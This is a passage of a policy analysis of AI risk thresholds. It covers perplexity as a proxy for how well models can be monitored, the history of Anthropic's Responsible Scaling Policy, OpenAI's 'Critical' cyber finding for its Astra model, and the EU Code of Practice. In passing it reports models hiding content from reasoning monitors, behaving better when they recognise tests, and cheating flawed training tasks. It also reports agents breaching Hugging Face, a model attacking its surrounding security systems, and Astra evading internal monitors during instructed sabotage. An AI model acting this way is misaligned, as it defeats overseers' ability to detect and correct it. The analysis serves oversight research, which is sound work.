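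Pachocki had already conceded part of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he named, including that written reasoning drastically raises ability without lowering perplexity. He argues that surprising new abilities mainly appear when pretraining improves, and Kaplan's table does not refute that. Loss may also have become more informative. OpenAI's curve was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026.

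But the evidence that particular abilities correspond to particular scores comes from one company's models. The model that scored 0.76 was newer than the others and had presumably benefited from other improvements, so nobody can tell how much of its mathematical skill came from the lower loss. As thezvi points out, we would expect this kind of correlation if everything were improving at once. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might result from how it was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

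Equal drops in loss may not mean equal gains in ability either. Text is always partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach that floor, smaller drops in loss will bring larger jumps in intelligence. A drop from 0.70 to 0.69 might mean a far larger gain in ability than one from 0.91 to 0.90.

A binding limit would also change how developers behave. Kaplan warned that they could stop pretraining just short of it and put the saved computing power into reinforcement learning. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company moved its Astra model into more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web.

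Such a shift could make models less safe. Flawed reinforcement-learning tasks can teach a model to cheat for a higher score. Anthropic's automated tests have found less misaligned behavior in its larger pretrained models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A cap on pretraining might therefore push developers toward models that behave worse. The test results are weak evidence, though. Kaplan acknowledged that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and they may behave better as a result.

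### The unknown link to monitoring

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on monitoring, so the most useful figure would be the perplexity at which monitoring stops being reliable. OpenAI has not published one. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Monitoring could fail before or after scores reach that range.

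There are reasons to expect some connection between a model's perplexity and how well people can monitor it. In an essay in September, Pachocki gave three reasons why reading a model's reasoning was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, which gives them an incentive to hide things. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They are becoming smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Only the last reason follows fairly directly from better pretraining, while the others depend on how a developer trains and uses the model afterward. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how well people can monitor them.

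Kaplan agreed that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to. But he thought developers could still track specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations, if they strengthened their monitoring models as the monitored models grew. On that view, there may be no fixed score at which monitoring fails, because failure depends on the monitor as well as the model.

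Researchers could measure the connection by taking models with a range of scores, planting the same kinds of misconduct in each, and counting how much a standard monitor caught. Suppose it caught 97% at a score of 0.90, 95% at 0.82 and 70% at 0.76. Monitoring would seem to deteriorate between 0.82 and 0.76, and a developer could set a provisional limit near 0.82. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on models with similar scores but different later training. If detection among models scoring around 0.76 ranged from 50% to 95%, perplexity would be a poor basis for the limit.

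### What a proxy can decide in the meantime

Perplexity is only a proxy for what a direct test of monitoring measures, but a threshold on it can be applied earlier. Researchers can forecast a model's loss before they train it, but they can test a monitor on the model only once the model exists. By then the developer may already be using it for research. Anthropic's published curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last is markedly more capable than anything the company had released, according to 机器之心. A rule that takes effect at release would come too late to address any danger from earlier internal use.

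A rule can therefore reasonably use a proxy to set when a developer must test, even before anyone has measured how the proxy relates to risk. It could require a standard set of monitoring tests each time a developer's loss on its own fixed text falls by 0.02. Companies would not need comparable scores, since each would measure the fall from its own last tested model. thezvi similarly thinks that the path of scores within one family of models matters most at first. The rule could also require the same tests whenever a capability index rises by a set amount, to cover progress that perplexity misses. Kaplan would combine such an index with resident outside auditors, a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

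With this rule, a badly chosen interval would lead to some unnecessary testing or leave a longer gap between tests. Each round would also provide data on how monitoring changes with perplexity. A compute threshold used as a filter can provide similar data if the models above it all take the same tests and the regulator also tests a sample of those below it. A regulator that never tests models below the threshold can't find out for itself that capable models have moved there. In 2026, this became known only because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed it.

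Using a proxy to order a halt or to declare a model safe is harder to justify. A low compute total does not show that a model is harmless, and neither does a high perplexity, as o3 demonstrates. The case for a halt depends on how bad the harm could be. If losing control of a model could be irreversible, developers might agree not to train below the lowest loss at which they have shown that monitoring works. They would need good evidence that monitoring works now, but would not need to know at what loss it fails. They would also have to restrict reinforcement learning separately and accept that the limit might hold back harmless models.

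They may not have long to collect that evidence. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on monitoring will speed up as much.

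## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied its rules to dangerous abilities rather than to proxies for what a model can do, such as training compute and perplexity, although nobody yet had a reliable way to measure those abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy and that eleven others later adopted similar ones. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic writes the thresholds and decides whether its own models have crossed them.

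### The 2023 design

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated level of ability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't know what models several generations away would require.

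Anthropic hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic also expected to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It already suspected that it could not meet the highest levels alone, and hoped that by the time those levels applied, the danger would be obvious enough for governments to help.

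PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready in time. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

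The numbers in the early policy applied to testing. Anthropic had to test its models every three months. The tests also had to leave a margin, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin. Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on rough estimates. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

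Anthropic extended the interval to six months and noted in the new policy that the margin was a problem. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the sixfold margin was a more serious problem because Anthropic had committed to a number before it knew how to measure the margin.

### The biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to guard against attackers with modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, a model crosses the corresponding threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The threshold covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

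The definition has no numeric cut-off. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%. One evaluator might call that significant help because the chance has doubled, while another might disagree because 98% of novices still fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that several evaluators should reach the same verdict, which would be hard to achieve here.

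In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold for stronger attackers, covering models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and divided the rest into novel and non-novel weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses it if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a novel weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

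This newer threshold also specifies a baseline. Evaluators compare the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' newer models therefore can't raise the baseline.

### The May 2025 activation

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. They included classifiers, smaller AI models that would check prompts and answers as they appeared and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for misuse the classifiers had missed, and staff would retrain the classifiers when someone found a new way around them. Anthropic also planned to vet customers who needed exemptions.

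In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the models concerned as a precaution. It had not shown that any of them could help a novice build a weapon, but their abilities had come close enough to the threshold that it could not confidently rule this out.

As with Lorden's stormwater samples, the effect of weak measurement depended on who had to prove what. Because Anthropic acted unless it could rule the danger out, poor tests led to more safeguards. It could take this approach in 2025 because ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost. If the models had been harmless, the company would still have spent money on classifiers and presumably refused some legitimate biology questions.

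Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. Under the previous version, the only insiders the company did not have to defend against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it let the company meet the standard without defending against some of the people best placed to steal a model.

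### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a given model was low. Passing those tests didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either, because someone who can get correct answers from a model may still fail at the laboratory work. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

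To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive "wet-lab" trial, one with real laboratory work. Anthropic described the results as ambiguous, and its announcement doesn't include the trial's design or any figures. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

A hypothetical trial shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, and 60 others with only the internet. Nine succeed with the model and five without it. The model seems to have nearly doubled the success rate, from 8% to 15%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in favor of the internet to 18 in favor of the model. Quadrupling the number of volunteers would only halve that range and would probably make the trial take longer.

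The delay limits what a trial can establish. If an old model gave novices a lot of help, a stronger successor probably does too, so even a late result can justify safeguards. But if the old model gave little help, its successor might still give a lot, so a late result can't show that newer models are safe.

In Anthropic's November 2026 exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2, experts worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original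 its ideas were.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic could announce in advance that a feasibility score of, for instance, 6 will trigger an outside review. The number would be arbitrary, but outsiders could see whether the company later changed it.

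### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic expected the next levels of safeguards to be much harder to meet than ASL-3. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A threshold that triggers such demanding safeguards also gives a company a reason not to declare that its model has crossed the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as one reason for the rewrite, which Holden Karnofsky led. The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

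Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It separated Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarizes both as of version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
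| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires security against state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
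| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic separates its commitments from its recommendations by what one company can realistically do alone, so better evidence of danger would not by itself turn a recommendation into a commitment. The San Francisco Bay Regional Water Board's proposed split between "shall do" and "should do" depended instead on the quality of the evidence.

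Anthropic's policy no longer implies a promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, and under version 3.4 it would "strongly consider" doing so. It has kept a firmer commitment to delay in one situation, when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close and has, or will soon have, a model that passes the automated-research threshold. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in that situation.

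Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old commitments. The report covers all released models and some internal ones, and in it Anthropic must explain whether it thinks any of these models have crossed a threshold and why the benefits justify the risks. Outside review is required only if a model has passed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

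Anthropic also publishes nonbinding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the goal was specific enough that someone else could repeat the comparison.

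Outsiders can also notice when Anthropic skips a required document. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic broke its new policy by giving customers access to a much more capable model without publishing the required discussion of the model's risks. This argument depends partly on whether limited access counts as public deployment, and the critic doubts that the lapse did much to raise catastrophic risk. Anthropic revised its rules for such updates in May. An outsider would find it much harder to establish that the same model had crossed the biological-weapons threshold.

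### A threshold with a number in it

The threshold for automated research changed in a similar way, except that Anthropic added a number to it. Until February 2026, the policy had a lower threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

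Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, leaving only a much higher one. Under version 3.4, a company's models cross that threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, they would instead improve by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

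A doubling in the rate of progress can be measured only against a baseline. Anthropic uses the fastest sustained progress it saw without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. That baseline gets harder to establish the longer researchers have been using AI. If AI contributed to progress in the baseline period, the baseline will be too high and the later acceleration will look too small.

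METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research with access to internal data. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Because that interval includes the threshold of twice the earlier rate, METR could not tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, even after an unusually thorough investigation. The estimate also depended on METR's internal access, since adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

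In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR criticized the first Risk Report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

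Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, it had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. thezvi thought METR's findings left Anthropic no basis for confidence about Mythos 5.2.

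The number made the disagreement more specific, although the ambiguity remained. METR and Anthropic can argue about whether progress has doubled, which data to include and what baseline to use. Nobody can argue as specifically about "significantly help" until someone decides how much help is significant.

### Progress or retreat

Defenders of the policy can point to Anthropic's classifiers, which the company says the ASL-3 requirements pushed it to develop. Some other companies have since built similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks of this general kind.

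Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not provide adequate safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that Anthropic had weakened only its plans for future safeguards, not its existing ones.

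Critics emphasize that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the commitment, but argued that the reversal would make it harder for anyone to trust the company or for labs and governments to coordinate. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", though the company had known about competition when it made them.

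In a follow-up post, thezvi called the new version a plan of action, because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust its judgment. He cited two other critics. Peter Wildeford thinks voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, while in the lead, doesn't meet the standards it recommends to others. A commenter, aysja, thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic no longer trusted itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause.

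Williams and Freund share some of these worries. They think other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also argue that if competition prevents Anthropic from being more careful, it should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

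The record fits both accounts, and the difficulty of implementing the safeguards explains much of the difference between 2025 and 2026. When Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed the biology threshold, the safeguards were practical and it introduced them. When it faced similar doubt about later thresholds, the required safeguards might have been impossible for one company to implement, and it changed the policy. Because the thresholds were vague, Anthropic could respond either way. Precise thresholds would have made a retreat more visible but would not have made the safeguards easier to implement.

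### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty about hacking in August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

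OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after a few days of testing it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. While still uncertain, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

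OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures. OpenAI was also responding to its agents' breach of Hugging Face, and it dates the two-week pause to that incident. But the requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use followed directly from the August 7 finding.

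On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and used two flaws nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

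OpenAI could settle the question in weeks because hacking is much easier to test than weapon-making. A tester can let a model attack a real browser in an isolated environment and see whether the attack works. Nobody can responsibly test the biological threshold by letting novices build a weapon, so researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes. OpenAI still had to use judgment because it had not defined how many systems count as "many".

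Anthropic had no equivalent threshold for cyber operations. Its earlier policy had only listed them as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 dropped the reference. When the company restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. Anthropic therefore limited a release even though no threshold required it to. Critics can reply that its policy did not cover the danger that mattered most at the time.

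OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face breach, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

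## The EU Code of Practice: risk tiers that companies must set in advance

When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first thresholds, no law specified what a threshold had to contain, but EU rules now do to some extent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs in this group. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a process for doing this, in which the company has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached.

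The code is therefore a process standard that requires each signatory to set its own thresholds. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### The steps

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. The framework must contain its risk tiers, the safeguards needed at each tier, and an estimate of when the signatory will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

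Before releasing a model, the company works through the following steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. It analyzes each risk by gathering outside information, such as incident records and forecasts, and by testing the model. It then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be numeric, such as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, or verbal, such as "unlikely" and "high".
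3. It compares the results with its tiers.
4. It adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. It reports to the AI Office. The report must justify the decision, describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

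The company also runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it can define by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. According to one of the code's recitals, record-keeping has to start before anything goes wrong because, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered or overwritten. The suggested monitoring methods include collecting information about users who break the model's rules, which could help calculate a misuse rate. But these methods are only examples, so two companies' records may not be comparable.

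### What Measure 4.1 requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". A company may add other metrics, such as risk estimates. It may replace tiers with other criteria only where tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four compulsory risks.

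A tier can be measurable without containing a number. A tier for hacking could be a score of 80% on a fixed set of tasks, or the ability to take over a fully patched browser without human help, which a tester can mark as present or absent. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold is harder to call measurable.

Crossing a tier does not itself break the code, so a tier is not a numeric limit. But it can have greater consequences than crossing an ordinary action level, because the company must not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable.

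Because the company must define a tier that its model has not reached, it has to choose a threshold before it has a finished product that crosses it. Koessler and colleagues favored early thresholds for this reason. But the company still decides where to put the tier, and could put it so high that no model reaches it for years. The main protection against this is that the company must justify to the AI Office how its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

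The code does not fix the size of the safety margin. It requires the company to consider that the model may improve after the assessment, that testers may not have elicited its best performance, and that people may get around the safeguards. It also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which suggests a way to calculate a margin.

Suppose a company's next tier starts at 80% on a set of hacking tasks, and a new model scores 69%. Better prompts and tools raised the scores of five earlier models by 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13 points in the six months after their first test. If the company adds the average gain, 7 points, the new model's adjusted score is 76%, which is below the tier. If it adds the largest gain, the adjusted score is 82% and the model needs stronger safeguards. EPA derived its variability factors for poultry plants from similar records. A company without such records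 has to guess, as Anthropic did with the sixfold margin in its 2023 policy.

### Broad duties first, specific rules later

The code resembles a strategy that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended a year earlier. Anderljung was also a vice-chair of one of the code's working groups. The paper distinguishes principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, from rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. With a specific rule, companies know what is required, and regulators can enforce it more easily and cheaply. But rules can quickly become outdated, and companies may comply without thinking about safety. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know exactly what companies should do.

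Policymakers can decide how specific to make each requirement and change this later. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies comply, and urgently building regulators' capacity. They think the approach should probably become more rule-based over time.

This advice depends on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly; many safety practices are new; developers are in the best position to improve these practices; developers' incentives differ from the public interest; regulators have limited expertise and information; regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

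The first two assumptions still look right in late 2026. Anthropic, for instance, has struggled to establish how much its models help novices with biological weapons. The assumption about regulators' judgment is more doubtful. An official who could not design a good test for biological danger may also be unable to judge a company's test.

The stormwater record also gives reason to doubt that rules will follow. California's 1997 industrial permit never produced the data needed to set most numeric limits. But the permit also lacked the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues want, so its failure is better evidence that close oversight is needed than that their strategy is wrong.

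Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worked on both this paper and the one that recommended capability thresholds. The two positions are compatible because a government can require companies to have thresholds without choosing the values itself.

### How measurable the companies' thresholds are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic,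 with a median of 18%.

Companies did worse when the criterion asked for numbers:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in words | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | 3 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds in numbers | 25% (Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI) | 8 of 12 |
| Numeric targets for security against theft of the model | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 11 of 12 |
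| Numeric targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

Amazon's score of 25% for numeric capability thresholds could be generous. Amazon received it for explaining that controlled trials can measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives an attacker, but did not specify how much uplift would cross its threshold. OpenAI set a numeric threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

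The low scores for misuse safeguards are harder to excuse, because a company can try 1,000 known tricks for getting around its safeguards and count how many work. It could then set a maximum success rate, such as 1%. None of the 12 frameworks contained a target like this.

Some companies were more willing to put numbers on their procedures. Naver promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to check any model pretrained with more than 10^26 operations, and to repeat the check at least every six months.

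Two companies removed numbers they had already published. Google DeepMind had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example in its threshold for automated research, but version 3.0 of its framework mentions only "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they tracked at the two companies. Under the EU code, a signatory that revises its framework must give the AI Office a changelog explaining how and why.

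These scores measure what an outsider can verify, so a low score does not show that a company is breaking the code. The AI Office sees unredacted frameworks, and a company's internal practices may be better than those it publishes. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall, but G42 scored only 10% for numeric capability thresholds. A more important limitation is that the study scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could score well for numeric thresholds that were too high to catch anything dangerous.

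### Meta's objection to fixed metrics

Meta scored zero for numeric capability thresholds. It wrote in its framework that, with current tests, it was "not possible to define a fixed set of quantitative metrics" that would show when a model had all the abilities a given attack requires. Meta left that judgment to experts who weigh the evidence.

Meta bases its thresholds on scenarios, such as an automated attack that takes over a fully patched corporate network. It describes them as "precise and durable", according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They are probably more durable than test scores. Microsoft, for example, uses a benchmark for its first check only if the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve. A threshold of 80% on one of those tests might be useless two years later, while taking over a corporate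 network would still be dangerous.

The scenarios are less precise than Meta suggests, because someone still has to decide how much a model contributes to them. In Meta's first framework, the critical threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could put Meta's own model below the threshold. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, applies to models that would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. A model's classification now depends less on what rivals do, but people can still disagree about what is substantial. Meta still has no fixed set of evaluations, and two of its executives assign each model's risk level.

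Stelling and colleagues reply that Meta should publish the tests and thresholds it currently uses, even if they are conservative estimates that it will later improve. This answers most of Meta's objection to a fixed set of metrics. A company can keep the same scenario and replace the test, provided it dates each version and explains the change. Outsiders could then tell an improved test from a relaxed standard.

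Other companies have also had trouble setting thresholds. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold but says that setting and evaluating such thresholds "can be challenging".

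According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum has also warned that static thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument against one company binding itself permanently, but a weaker one against a common threshold that a regulator applies to every company and updates on a schedule.

### How the code could lead to firmer numbers

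The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It could press for more precise tiers under the present code, which already requires them to be measurable. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample of test results if it doubts a company's assessment of its own model.

The code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", so a good practice at one company can become the standard for the others. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score only 25% on numeric capability thresholds, because no company has done better. Companies can't copy better thresholds until someone does the research to justify them.

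Companies may also be reluctant to go first. Like the cities in the San Francisco Bay water board's 2006 warning, an AI company that publishes a strict threshold could face a regulator that expects it to meet a stricter one the next year. Under California's SB 53, a company can also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and violations of a numeric commitment are easier to prove than violations of a vague one. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers gives companies a reason to set thresholds anyway, if the AI Office enforces it.

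The reports could eventually provide a baseline. Signatories must submit their test results, with comparisons to human performance where applicable, and their forecasts of when they will reach the next tier. The AI Office could check those forecasts against what happened and learn how much warning companies usually have. It could also compare how much different safeguards reduce the success of attacks.

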